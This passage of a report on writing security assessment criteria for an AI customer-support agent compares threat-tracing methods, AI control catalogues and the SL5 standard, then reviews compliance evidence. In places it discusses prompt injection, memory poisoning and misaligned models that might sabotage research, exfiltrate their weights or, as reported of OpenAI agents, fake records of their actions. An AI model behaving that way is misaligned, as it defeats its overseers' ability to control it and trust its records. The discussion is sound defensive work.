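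A departure is also different from a requirement that doesn't apply. The Australian standard divides AI systems into four groups by how much of the system an agency builds itself. The booking company's system would be in the second group, which covers systems that use an existing model but are otherwise managed in-house. For this group, the statements on data and training are "conditional", meaning the agency may need an agreement with the provider, or rigorous testing and monitoring. If the agency fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own examples), responsibility for applying the standard passes from the vendor to the agency.

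### Tracing in both directions

OWASP SAMM recommends linking each threat in the threat model to the design feature that counters it, and logging every unhandled threat as a defect. For the booking company, the threats to check are MATRA's nine scenarios. The table combines two of them, theft of credentials and theft of source code.

| Threat | Criteria | Would meeting them counter the threat? |
|---|---|---|
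| Customer records stolen | 1, 2 | Yes, unless the attacker controls the customer's mailbox |
| Bookings or invoices corrupted | 3 | Mostly, though a customer may confirm a wrong change |
| Platform overloaded by queries | 4 | Yes for long queries, but many short ones could still slow it down |
| Credentials or source code stolen | 1 | No, because a malicious customer can receive them in a reply |
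| Unauthorised messages sent | 1 | Only if they go to people who aren't on the list |
| Security settings weakened | 1, 3, 4, 5 | Only for the settings that these criteria test |
| Customers tricked by the agent's messages | None | |
| Long-term memory poisoned | None | |

Two threats have no criterion, and a check for empty cells would find them. The problem with credentials and source code is harder to notice because that row does have a criterion. Only the right-hand column, which serves the same purpose as the justification in Common Criteria, shows that the criterion fails against the attacker Van hamme and colleagues consider most realistic. The company needs a sixth criterion requiring that a session reading customer email cannot open the workspace files. The assessor can test this by trying to open a workspace file from such a session.

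Tracing the criteria back to the threats reveals a different mistake. Criterion 5 appears in the table only because the permissions on the log are a security setting. But the log records which email and command led to each change mainly so that people can work out afterwards what happened, and none of the nine scenarios covers a failure to do that. Under Common Criteria, a requirement with no purpose in the security problem is "spurious", and the author should remove or explain it. Here the criterion is sound, but the threat list is missing a tenth scenario, in which nobody can reconstruct what the agent did. The company should add it, since it had already decided to count the model itself as a threat source, and agents at OpenAI had faked records of their actions.

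Australia's agentic addendum, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced in June, includes a published example of tracing criteria to risks. A table in the agency's introduction to the addendum lists nine risks, the recommended response to each, and the criteria that put the response into practice. For instance, the risk that an agent keeps too much data leads to guidance on managing its memory, and then to a criterion on how long to keep memories and how to protect them from poisoning. A reader can look up why a criterion exists, which many checklists don't allow.

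The links are fairly loose, though. The table connects the risk of lacking decision points and approvals to all seven design criteria, including one about coping with growth in the system, which has little obvious connection to approvals. It gives no reasons for individual links, but an agency could add a justification column, like the one in the table for the support agent.

The agency also needs to keep the tracing up to date. The main standard has a required criterion on auditability. Its notes suggest tracing decisions and changes from requirements through to operational impacts, and recording who changed the system, under what authority and why. If someone at the booking company raises the limit of 20 changes an hour to 200, the agency should be able to follow the record of that change to criterion 3, and from there to the threat of corrupted bookings.

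Findings can also improve the architecture. At the highest maturity level in OWASP SAMM, an organisation identifies the threats its systems repeatedly fail to address and updates its reference architectures to address them. If a company reviewed five agents and found that three could edit their own recipient lists, it should add a protected list to the architecture so that the sixth agent starts with one. A small company with no reference architecture can follow another SAMM suggestion by choosing one project early on and building its security features so that other projects can reuse them. SAMM also says that reference platforms shorten audits and security reviews, which is plausible, but it gives no figures.

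### Presence, effectiveness or outcome?

A criterion can ask whether a control exists, whether it works, or whether the harm it should prevent has happened. For the recipient list, the three versions might be:

- Presence: the relay has a recipient list, and someone has switched it on.
- Effectiveness: the relay blocks test messages to unlisted addresses by every route.
- Outcome: in the past 90 days, nobody received another customer's data.

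At the design stage, an assessor can only check whether a control is present, because there is nothing to run yet. But a list can be present and still cover only email, so the company needs to check its effectiveness before launch. NIST describes three ways to gather evidence: examining documents and settings, interviewing people, and testing. Examination and interviews are usually enough to establish that a control is present, but establishing its effectiveness nearly always requires a test.

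OWASP SAMM's reviews become more demanding in much the same way. In the first stage, reviewers check whether general mechanisms such as authentication and logging are in place. Later they cover every interface, and at the most advanced stage they evaluate, at least once a year, how well the controls prevent, detect and respond to attacks.

The test should be as hard as the attack it represents. Common Criteria gives an example of a mismatch, where the threats include a very capable attacker but the evaluation includes little or no search for vulnerabilities. A malicious customer with few technical skills will probably try only the obvious routes. If the company is also worried about a competitor with a skilled programmer, the assessor needs a day or two to look for routes that aren't on the diagram.

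The company cares most about outcomes, but they are poor evidence about rare events. If the agent leaked data once every two years on average, 88% of 90-day periods would contain no leak, so the company would usually meet the outcome criterion even with a control that didn't work.

Outcomes are much more useful for frequent mistakes. The company decided to reopen its decision if more than 2% of booking changes were wrong in any month. The agent makes about 870 changes a month, and to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, a reviewer would have to check 149 of them and find no mistakes. Even if the true rate were 1%, as the agent's owner expects, the sample would contain at least one mistake nearly four times out of five, so a system well within the limit would usually fail the check. The company would do better to use the sample as a warning, and check the whole month's changes if it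 contains more than two or three mistakes.

For the support agent, criteria about attacks should therefore be based on effectiveness, and a criterion about ordinary errors on outcomes.

### Pass or fail, or a score?

All five criteria for the agent are pass-or-fail. Many organisations prefer grades, and zero trust shows how to produce them from an architecture. NIST described it through seven principles, which set out an ideal but no steps towards it. CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, turned the ideal into steps. It divides an organisation's security into five pillars (identity, devices, networks, applications and data), splits each pillar into functions, and describes each function at four levels. The levels for access to data are, in shortened form:

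| Level | Access to data |
|---|---|
| Traditional | Fixed permissions |
| Initial | The agency begins to automate access controls and to limit people to what they need |
| Advanced | Automated controls consider identity, device risk, the application and the type of data, with time limits where applicable |
| Optimal | People get just enough access, just when they need it, and the agency continuously reviews their permissions |

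The upper levels clearly reflect NIST's principles of granting access one session at a time and basing it on changing conditions. Levels are useful because the move to zero trust may take years. An agency at the lowest level can use the table to find its next step, whereas it would fail a pass-or-fail test every year and learn little from it.

However, the wording is hard to apply consistently, because two assessors could easily disagree about whether an agency has "begun" to automate something. The 2023 version of the model also added functions and renamed others, so an agency can't directly compare its new results with those from the 2021 version. The tables don't link each function to a threat either, which makes it difficult to say what an agency at the Initial level is still exposed to.

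A single overall score would make this worse. An organisation at the top level in four pillars and the bottom level in data would average 3.4 out of 4, although an attacker who wants data would face only the weak pillar. CISA avoids this by letting each pillar progress at its own pace, but managers who want a single number may still calculate the average.

SAMM's answers mainly measure how widely an organisation follows a practice. The options are "no", "yes, for some applications", "for at least half" and "for most or all". A company could truthfully choose "at least half" while leaving out the one application that can send money.

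Some decisions need a yes or no. In the agentic addendum, the Digital Transformation Agency says agencies must not go beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed the quality, governance and security of their data. A grade would settle whether the project can go ahead only if someone had also set a minimum.

The attack trees can help assessors choose how to score each criterion. Criteria that close off an attacker's alternatives should be pass-or-fail. Suppose the booking company instead graded criterion 1, with one point for a list that covers email, two for a list that also covers Telegram, and three for a list that covers every route out. An attacker could still use the browser to steal data from a system with two points, so the risk of theft would have hardly changed. Grades suit work in which each step helps by itself, such as training staff or reducing the time it takes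 to notice a mistake.

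## Which published architectures and control catalogues can supply criteria?

The booking company wrote its criteria from its own threat model and an architecture for ordinary networks. Several organisations also publish controls specifically for AI systems, and a company can take criteria from them if it knows which texts are finished and what kind of system each one covers. The closest match for the support agent appears to be an overlay that NIST is planning for single agents. NIST had not released any of its text when it last updated the project's website on 20 October 2026.

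### Five planned overlays and one outline

NIST SP 800-53 is a general catalogue of security and privacy controls. Each control has a code, such as AC-6 (AC stands for access control) for least privilege, the rule that people and programs get only the permissions they need. Many controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as how often to run a test. A control overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting the controls that matter, filling in some of the blanks and adding guidance.

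NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five use cases:

- adapting and using a generative assistant, such as a large language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- developing AI systems

The project is behind schedule. NIST first hoped to issue a public draft for one use case early in fiscal year 2026 (late 2025). In an annotated outline for a January workshop, NIST (2026) moved this to between April and June, and planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) shows that drafting was still under way at the end of April. The January outline, which covers predictive AI, is the only overlay text that the project's website lists.

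On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST then renamed the overlays project from COSAiS to COSIS. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order gives SI the meaning that AI already had in US law, so the overlays still cover the same systems. NIST has left its older documents unchanged, so a search needs both names. The term "SI controls" is now ambiguous, because SP 800-53 already used SI as the code for "system and information integrity".

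NIST builds an overlay by matching the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to controls, identifying the controls it assumes an organisation already has, and tailoring controls to the use case. Each control in the outline ends with the codes of the attacks it should counter. These codes are useful for tracing controls to attacks, but someone needs to check them. For example, the denial-of-service control carries the code for model extraction, an attack that copies a model rather than making it unavailable. The control's guidance mentions "uncontrolled queries", which may be the connection, but NIST doesn't explain it.

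The outline covers 11 controls in detail and names 48 more for possible inclusion. NIST adds guidance to all 11, but fills in a blank for only one (scanning for vulnerabilities) and doesn't make any of the requirements stricter. An assessor who used these entries would mostly test the same requirements as before, with a better idea of where to look.

One of the 11 is threat modelling, which isn't in NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems. An organisation can therefore have that whole set in place without modelling any threats. The overlay would add threat modelling, and NIST expects developers to keep their understanding of the threats up to date from development to deployment.

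NIST assumes that the organisation already has a risk management process and the moderate-impact controls. A twenty-person company probably doesn't, and would lack many basic protections if it adopted only the overlay. NIST has asked reviewers to suggest alternatives to this assumption.

The attack codes may change too. Vassilev and colleagues released a draft new edition of their taxonomy on 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the draft as focusing on attacks on agents and indexing them separately. The January outline cites the 2025 edition, so the overlays for agents will presumably need the new index.

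A company can apply NIST's method without waiting for the overlays, because the catalogue, the 2025 taxonomy and NIST's procedures for assessing the controls are all available. NIST expects assessors to be able to use those procedures with the overlays.

### A profile of outcomes

NIST's second project is the Cyber AI Profile, which it now calls the Cyber SI Profile. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) organises the profile by the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Each outcome describes a result, and the organisation chooses how to achieve it. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the part on securing AI systems is directly relevant to criteria for an agent.

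The text is a preliminary draft from December 2025. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports more than 1,400 comments on it, and in mid-November 2026 NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The draft assigns each outcome a priority level, which would make choosing criteria easier, but commenters asked for clearer definitions. In April, NIST discussed four options that ranged from refining the levels to removing them, so a company shouldn't base a pass mark on them yet.

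The profile already works reasonably well as an index. One of its outcomes is that an organisation manages the identities and credentials of its users, services and hardware. In the sample entry, NIST advises giving AI systems unique identities so that people can trace their actions, and lists 14 related controls from SP 800-53. The booking company could turn this into a criterion: the agent has its own account, which no person uses, and each log entry names the account that performed the action.

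### Catalogues that are ready to use

The Cloud Security Alliance released version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix in June 2026. The matrix has 18 domains and separate guidance for different roles, including model providers and application providers. An application provider builds a product on a model, so the booking company fits that role fairly well.

The controls are short and general, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) breaks each one into checks for an auditor. For secure development, the auditor verifies that the company requires threat modelling for risks such as prompt injection and data leaking through the model's answers, and asks to see completed threat models, so a company can't pass with a policy alone. The auditor still has to decide whether a threat model is any good, and the Alliance tells auditors to use their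 professional judgement.

Another control in the matrix requires an independent assessment at least once a year. The advice on carrying out the controls is less specific to each role. In the audit domain, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) mostly repeats the advice for all providers.

Microsoft's cloud security benchmark has seven controls for AI. For each one, Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Security* describes the risk, lists related attack techniques, gives steps and an example for Azure (Microsoft's cloud service), and names the matching controls in SP 800-53 and other catalogues. The first control permits only approved models and comes with a test, which is to try deploying both an approved and an unapproved model and check that the system blocks the unapproved one. A company that doesn't use Azure would need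 a different tool to block models but could use the same test.

Microsoft's attack references are less reliable than its tests. Prompt injection and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions) each have one code under the second control and a different code under the third. A company reusing these references should first look up each code in MITRE ATLAS.

HITRUST, a certification body, offers an AI security certification with up to 44 requirements and a list of 13 threats. Three of the requirements correspond to the last three of Shostack's four questions, and the third of these requirements calls for security tests such as red teaming.

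Only organisations that provide an AI system can get the certificate, but they don't need to have trained the model. In one of HITRUST's examples, a software vendor that sends online reviews to an OpenAI model qualifies, but a job board whose staff upload CVs to a chatbot by hand doesn't, because its own software contains no AI. The booking company would probably qualify, since its agent is connected to its database and messaging.

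The certificate is attached to a broader HITRUST assessment and lasts one or two years. An agent can gain many tools in two years, so a customer who relies on the certificate should ask what the agent could do when the assessor examined it. HITRUST also lets companies "inherit" requirements that their cloud provider already meets, and estimates that health companies may be able to inherit 85% of the requirements in an assessment. That saves small companies a lot of work, but they still have to decide for themselves which bookings an agent may cancel.

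### Broader principles, and a list of tests

Google published its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023. Its risk map divides a generic AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application. For each risk, it lists controls and assigns them to the organisation that creates the model or the one that uses it. Google later added principles that agents should have clear human controllers, limited powers and observable actions. SAIF helps find gaps in a data flow diagram, but its controls are mostly a sentence or two long, so the company using them would have to write the tests itself.

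The UK government's voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, from January 2025, has 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal, including one on evaluating threats. Each principle contains detailed provisions, addressed to particular groups such as developers and system operators and marked as required or recommended. The standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. ETSI warns in the specification that it may be revised or change status, so a company should record which of these texts, and which version, it used.

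A separate European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282, is still a draft. *Artificial intelligence* (Slovenski inštitut za standardizacijo, 2026) contains the May 2026 version. Companies can use it to prepare, but claiming conformity with it would be unwise.

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard comes closest to a ready-made list of tests. Each requirement begins with "Verify that" and belongs to one of three levels, so a team can choose how strict to be. Contributors write the standard in public and publish it in numbered releases.

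The table compares these sources.

| Source and status | Written for | Unit | Link to threats | Evidence | Usual assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control overlays (outline of one) | Moderate-impact systems with basic controls in place | Tailored control | Attack codes for each control | Documents, interviews and tests | The organisation, or an assessor it chooses |
| Cyber AI Profile (preliminary draft) | Organisations that use AI or face attackers who do | Outcome | References to other catalogues | Left to the organisation | The organisation |
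| AI Controls Matrix (published) | Generative AI services, by role | Control with auditor's checks | Threats named in some checks | Policies, logs, test reports, threat models | An independent auditor, yearly |
| Cloud security benchmark (published) | AI applications, mainly on Azure | Control with steps | Risks and attack codes for each control | Settings, logs and some tests | The customer, partly with automated tools |
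| AI Security Certification (in use) | Deployed AI systems | Requirement | A list of 13 threats | Whatever the certification process requires | An outside assessor |
| SAIF (published) | A generic AI system | Risk with controls | Controls listed by risk | Mostly a self-assessment | The organisation |
| UK code and European standard (published) | AI systems throughout their life | Principle with provisions | One principle on threats | Mostly records and test results | Usually the organisation |
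| AI Security Verification Standard (open project) | AI applications | Verification requirement | Requirements grouped by subject | The result of each check | Anyone with the skills |

A small company could start with the auditor's checks in the AI Controls Matrix, because they show what an outsider would ask to see. It could then borrow tests from OWASP or Microsoft. It will have to set nearly all the numbers itself, such as the limit of 20 booking changes an hour, since these depend on the business.

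### Least privilege in three catalogues

Nearly every source covers limits on what an agent may do, so this control is a good way to compare them.

NIST's outline adds guidance to AC-6, the least privilege control. Under this guidance, an organisation identifies the minimum access rights for users, services, models and pipelines, and restricts service accounts to specific datasets and computing resources. It also "considers" giving each training pipeline, running model and monitoring agent its own identity. The attack codes listed with the guidance are for poisoning, which makes sense for predictive AI, where an account with too much access could change the training data. For an email agent, the main worry is what the agent could do after reading a malicious email.

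The Cloud Security Alliance has a control for agents, but its full text is "Establish security boundaries for agents." In the first check, the auditor verifies that the company has formally defined, documented, approved and communicated the agent's roles, authorised actions and accessible interfaces. The booking company could pass this check with a signed document that lets the agent write to every table in the database. The document would at least show the auditor that the permission exists and who approved it.

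Microsoft tells companies to restrict an agent's functions and plugins to the minimum they need for their intended purpose. It warns that an attacker could otherwise gain higher privileges, reach data the function didn't need, or move to other systems. This wording fits the support agent best, but an assessor can't apply it until someone has written down the purpose.

| Source | Requirement, in short | What the booking company has to add |
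|---|---|---|
| NIST | Give each user, service and model the minimum access | A list of the agent's accounts and what each can reach |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Define and approve the agent's boundaries | A reason for each permission, and a test of the boundary |
| Microsoft | Limit each function to its intended purpose | A list of purposes |

Combining the three gives a criterion an assessor can use. The company lists the agent's jobs, such as answering questions about a booking or moving it to another date, and the permissions each job requires. It then exports the agent's actual permissions from the database, the messaging accounts and the operating system. Any permission in the export but not in the list is a failure.

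Suppose the export shows 14 permissions and the jobs need only nine. The company removes the other five. The assessor then logs in with the agent's account and tries to use each one. All five attempts should fail. The company repeats the comparison whenever the agent gets a new tool.

This procedure finds unneeded permissions, but it can't show whether a necessary one is too dangerous. The agent needs to cancel bookings, so cancellation would be on both lists, and the company still needs the confirmation link and hourly limit from its design review.

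### SL5: starting from the world's most capable attackers

None of these catalogues gives much detail on the reasoning from attacker to control. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) does, for a system very different from the support agent. It sets out how a leading AI company could protect its most powerful models from the world's most capable states. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from AI companies. SL5 is short for Security Level 5, a name taken from a 2024 RAND Corporation report on securing model weights.

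Version 0.1, from March 2026, is a preliminary draft covering measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

The adversary is an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. It can spend years and up to $1 billion on the attack, and it has a state's infrastructure and existing access. The main target is a company close to automating its own AI research. A rival state would have a strong reason to steal such a company's models because they could speed up AI progress.

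The assets are the most capable models, the research and software that could help someone build similar ones, the data going into the models, and their outputs. The data is included because an attacker could poison it, and the outputs because an attacker could use them to train a copy.

An ordinary company network is connected to the internet and relies on detecting intruders. Against this adversary, Thiergart and colleagues don't rely on detection. Their architecture has an outer and an inner part:

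- The SL5 Network has no connection to any outside network. Researchers work in it, and AI models run experiments in it, inside confined environments with few privileges. It can link several sites through encrypted connections.
- Weight Enclaves are isolated areas within this network for systems that need direct access to the weights, for example to train or run a model. Each enclave stays in a single building, and only tested and cryptographically signed code can run there.

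With two zones, a model in an enclave can design an experiment, and the code for it then runs outside. With a single zone, either every experiment would have to wait for full testing and signing, which would make research very slow, or untested code would run next to the weights.

The controls form an overlay on SP 800-53. The overlay reproduces each NIST control word for word, then adds values for the blanks and its own guidance, so a reader can see exactly what is new. This suits companies that already use the catalogue. The overlay covers about forty controls. For roughly a quarter of them, mostly about suppliers, it mainly refers to existing NIST guidance.

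The table traces five of the controls back to the adversary. The tests in the last column are suggestions.

| What the adversary might do | SL5's addition | NIST control | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get past detection and send the weights out | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave | SC-7(10) | Send data out as fast as possible and measure the rate outside |
| Recruit or plant an employee | Two authorised people for critical operations on the weights | AC-3(2) | One authorised person tries to export test weights alone |
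| Know a secret flaw in one supplier's equipment | Two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other | SC-29 | Record the traffic between the devices and check that it is already encrypted |
| Take over the computer that hosts an AI chip | A chip that refuses the host access to its memory | SC-49 | Use full administrator rights on the host to try to read that memory |
| Hide an attack in outside data | A physically separate staging area where data waits for screening | AC-4 | Try to move an unscreened file into the network |

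### How slow is slow enough?

The limit on outgoing data is the most original of these controls, and it shows how much work remains before an assessor could use the standard. NIST's control requires organisations to prevent the exfiltration of information and to test for it at a frequency they choose. NIST's outline for predictive AI adds advice to this control about attackers who extract training data through queries. Thiergart and colleagues instead require hardware that physically caps the flow of data out of the enclave, so that stealing the weights takes too long even if nobody notices the attempt.

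They don't give a figure for the cap, but we can work through an example. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, and the company wants their theft to take at least a year:

maximum rate = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes / 31,500,000 seconds ≈ 32,000 bytes per second

Language models write text in word fragments called tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, the enclave could send out about 8,000 tokens a second, enough for only 160 copies of the model if each writes 50 tokens a second. An AI company automating its research would probably want to run many more. Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest ways to send less, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. Less capable models outside the enclave could also carry out experiments from a short plan.

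The cap also depends on assumptions about the size of the weights and the number of enclaves. An attacker who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size would need only three months to take them, instead of a year. If three enclaves held the same weights and each had its own cap, an attacker inside all three could take a third from each and finish in four months. A sound criterion would specify the smallest useful version of the weights and the total rate across all enclaves.

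Even a perfect cap on outbound data protects only large assets. A megabyte of research code would get through the same connection in about half a minute. The paper acknowledges that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that other cases need other controls.

The same idea applies to the booking company on a much smaller scale. Suppose it has 40,000 customers and the database lets the agent open at most 30 customers' records an hour. An attacker who got around every other control would still need 56 days to copy them all, which gives the company a fair chance of noticing. The assessor can test this limit by asking for a 31st customer's records within the hour.

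### What the SL5 draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues are unusually frank about what they don't know. They list three main questions:

- Can a private company vet its staff well enough, or does it need the government's help?
- Can anyone reliably detect malicious content in data, given that even the best current methods are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries"?
- Can long-distance connections between sites be made secure against a state? If not, companies may have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted disks, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

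The second question limits what an assessor can conclude about outside data. An assessor can establish that every file waits in the staging area until screening finishes, but not that screening catches a skilled attack. A company that passes could still let poisoned data in, and the assessor should state this limit when reporting the result.

An appendix lists more open questions: what threshold to set for the cap on outgoing data, whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and whether chips with the required security features will be available in time. Some companies may fail certain criteria for years because nobody sells the hardware.

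It is also unsettled who should do the assessing. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify its buildings, and the paper asks whether this provides "meaningful security assurance" compared with government accreditation. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because an officer who refuses to certify a site might delay the company's most valuable project. Independent challenge should remove that pressure.

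The most important omission is that this version contains no measures specific to misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The authors describe such a model as a distinct kind of insider threat that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. They explain that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against misaligned models, and that future versions will probably deal with the threat more directly.

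Controls that stop a spy from stealing the weights also largely work against a model trying to send them out itself. The cap on outgoing data and the lack of an internet connection apply equally to both. The overlap is much smaller for sabotage. Vetting and two-person rules were designed for people. A model whose job is to plan experiments and write code has a legitimate reason to send text out of the enclave all day, and a limit on the amount of text doesn't prevent a subtle mistake in an experiment.

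The message board behind the break-in at Hugging Face suggests at least one criterion to add. The SL5 draft requires confined environments for model-generated experiments, but no control specifically forbids one experiment from communicating with another. An assessor could start two experiments, have each try to leave a message for the other in every place they share, and fail the system if any message arrives.

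## When do criteria taken from industry practice mislead?

"Runs in a sandbox" is an easy criterion to copy from someone else's list, but it can mislead. The attack tree for the booking company's agent showed that the agent could pass and still be just as likely to leak customer records. An agent with no sandbox, no shell and a tightly limited database account would fail, although it would probably be much safer.

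A criterion should test whether a control works, not whether it exists, but a test only shows that the control worked on the day. Violino (2015) reports that 80% of businesses failed their interim assessment under PCI DSS, the security rules for companies that handle payment cards. The figure comes from three years of data, including assessments by Verizon staff at large firms in more than 30 countries. It suggests that many companies can't keep their controls working between full assessments.

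### Popular designs that nobody has tested

A company that derives its criteria from what its competitors do may copy their mistakes. NCC Group, the security firm that published *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, regularly finds applications in which a single model can call any function in any context. It also finds companies that treat content filters as secure design. Criteria drawn from an industry survey could easily include both habits, and most applications would then pass.

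NCC Group sells security assessments, and its clients aren't a random sample of companies, so its findings don't show how common these designs are. But its doubts about filters are consistent with the joint test described earlier, in which attacks beat most of 12 published defences.

Common practice often contains lessons from other people's accidents, and a design that a small company invents for itself has usually been tested even less. This is a good argument for old practices such as backups and separate accounts, which attackers have been testing for decades. The argument is much weaker for applications built on language models, where a practice's popularity is a good reason to test it but little evidence that it works.

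The remedy for a confused deputy limits a program to the permissions of whoever made the request. NCC Group's alternative is similar, but it limits the model to what the least trusted author of anything in its prompt could do. The same limit applies to a second model that reads the first one's output, since that output may contain an injected instruction.

The booking company still lacks a criterion for the threat of a poisoned memory, and this rule could supply one. The assessor sends the agent a support email, lets it save a summary to its long-term memory, and then starts a session as the developer. If the new session loads the summary and can still use the shell, the agent fails. The test doesn't depend on whether the model would obey any particular instruction.

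### How fast do the lists go out of date?

OpenAI began letting developers connect its models to outside functions in June 2023. NIST's taxonomy of attacks has had two editions since then, labelled 2023 and 2025. The draft that indexes attacks on agents separately appeared in November 2026, more than three years after OpenAI's release. MITRE revises ATLAS more often, every few months, so a company whose criteria cite ATLAS has to keep checking that they still match.

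Guides that collect other people's advice add a further delay. For *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) collected more than 1,200 resources on AI safety, security and governance. They stopped collecting in late 2025 and published in April 2026, three months before the break-in at Hugging Face. They call their guide a snapshot and describe recommended practices, especially detailed ones, as a "moving target".

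Crichton and colleagues also give the best reply, that AI models are still software and many principles engineers developed over decades continue to apply. Least privilege, for example, is much older than language models and will probably still apply after the current ones are replaced.

The principles that last are often too general to test, and the details that an assessor can test go out of date. A company can partly avoid this problem by making its criteria exact about its own system and keeping attack techniques in a separate, dated list. The criterion "Messages go only to addresses on the protected list" should remain sensible for as long as the agent sends messages, but the list of techniques for getting around it may need changing every few months.

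### Who writes the architectures, and who shares them?

Vendors contribute to many reference architectures and catalogues, such as NIST's zero trust implementations and Microsoft's AI controls. This can affect the result even when everyone involved is honest, because people who have spent years building a product tend to describe security as the problem it solves.

Excluding vendors would be worse, though, because they have seen more systems fail than almost anyone else. When rival vendors write an architecture together, each has a reason to object if it favours another's product, but less reason to object if it assumes that customers should buy something. One of the booking company's most useful controls was deleting a file that contained a password, and no vendor earns anything from that. A team can check for this bias by asking whether it could also meet a criterion by removing a tool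 or a permission.

Companies that use the same design also share its faults. The NCSC warns that attackers who know which open model a company started from can develop an attack on another model derived from it, then use that attack against the company. A public certificate that names a company's architecture could help attackers in a similar way.

Suppose 100 companies each write their own program for checking outgoing messages, and each program has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. About five companies will be exposed. If they all use one well-tested program with a 1% chance of a flaw, each company's risk falls from 5% to 1%, so a single company should usually choose the shared program. But an insurer or a regulator has to worry about the 1% chance that all 100 companies are exposed at once.

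### Do people stop looking once they have a list?

The NCSC says that its machine learning principles are neither a checklist nor a comprehensive framework "to grade a system or workflow". People can still use them that way, and a team with a deadline has good reason to stop once it has ticked every box.

Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme, certifies organisations that have five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and prompt software updates. Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 organisations that held the certificate or had let it lapse, and 516 that had never had it. Current and former holders rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never been certified. The certificate therefore doesn't seem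 to have made people complacent, although worried organisations may be more likely to apply.

In the same survey, the scheme appeared to be the only outside check on security for 53% of the certificate's users. If the five controls miss a problem at one of these organisations, no other assessor is likely to find it.

### Do compliant organisations suffer fewer breaches?

Payment card rules have the longest record. According to IAPP's *Study* (2010), Verizon examined 200 assessments and found that organisations with a data breach were 50% less likely than average to be compliant. Only 22% of organisations complied at their first assessment. If we take 22% as the average, about 11% of the breached organisations were compliant, and we can estimate the relative risk:

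- compliant organisations = 0.11 / 0.22 = 0.50 times the average risk
- other organisations = 0.89 / 0.78 = 1.14 times the average risk

Compliant organisations would then have had a little under half the risk of the others. This assumes that the breached organisations came from the same population as the assessed ones, which may be wrong. Investigators may also look harder for failures after a breach than assessors do in a routine assessment.

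Verizon later found an even stronger pattern. In preliminary results that Vijayan (2015) describes, none of the breached companies had fully complied at the time of the incident. But if only 20% of companies comply at any moment, as the interim assessments suggest, ten breached companies would all be non-compliant by chance 11% of the time. With 30 companies, this would be very unlikely to happen by chance, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how many breached companies there were.

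The council that runs the card standard argues that a fully compliant company can't be breached, so any company that is breached can't have been compliant. Vijayan calls the argument circular. It would also make the standard impossible to improve, because no breach could count as evidence of a missing requirement.

A 2011 survey is consistent with Verizon's figures. *PCI DSS-Compliant Companies Suffer Fewer Data Breaches* (Eddy, 2011) reports that the Ponemon Institute questioned 670 security practitioners. According to Dark Reading, 64% of compliant organisations had suffered no breach of card data in two years, compared with 38% of the others. The survey's sponsor, Imperva, sells data security products, and the respondents were reporting on their own employers. Oddly, 88% of them didn't support the claim that compliance reduces breaches, according to Silicon UK. They may have thought that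 the compliant companies also had bigger security budgets.

For Cyber Essentials, Pye Tait Consulting cites insurance data from 2022, in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same policy and no certificate. Comparing organisations with the same policy removes some differences between the groups, but the main difference remains, which is that certified organisations chose to apply. The Record reports that about 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate, fewer than 1%, and such a small group is unlikely to be typical. Many users also thought they would have adopted the controls without the scheme. If they are right, the controls may explain the difference in claims, but the certificate itself contributed much less.

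St. James's Place, a wealth management firm, required its partner organisations to get Cyber Essentials Plus, a version in which an independent assessor tests the controls. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* reports a drop of about 80% in security incidents. This is better evidence in one respect, because the partners didn't choose whether to get certified. But there was no comparison group, and the firm may have made other improvements at the same time.

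For *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) obtained reports on 50 real incidents from a security company, 45 of them detailed enough to use. For each of those 45, they drew a fault tree, which resembles an attack tree but reconstructs an attack that has already happened. They then marked the points where a control could have stopped the attack.

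At the first phase of the attack, the five controls would have been enough in 17 of the 45 cases. The other 28 also needed controls from outside the scheme. Across all phases, the trees contained 209 points where a control could have blocked the attacker:

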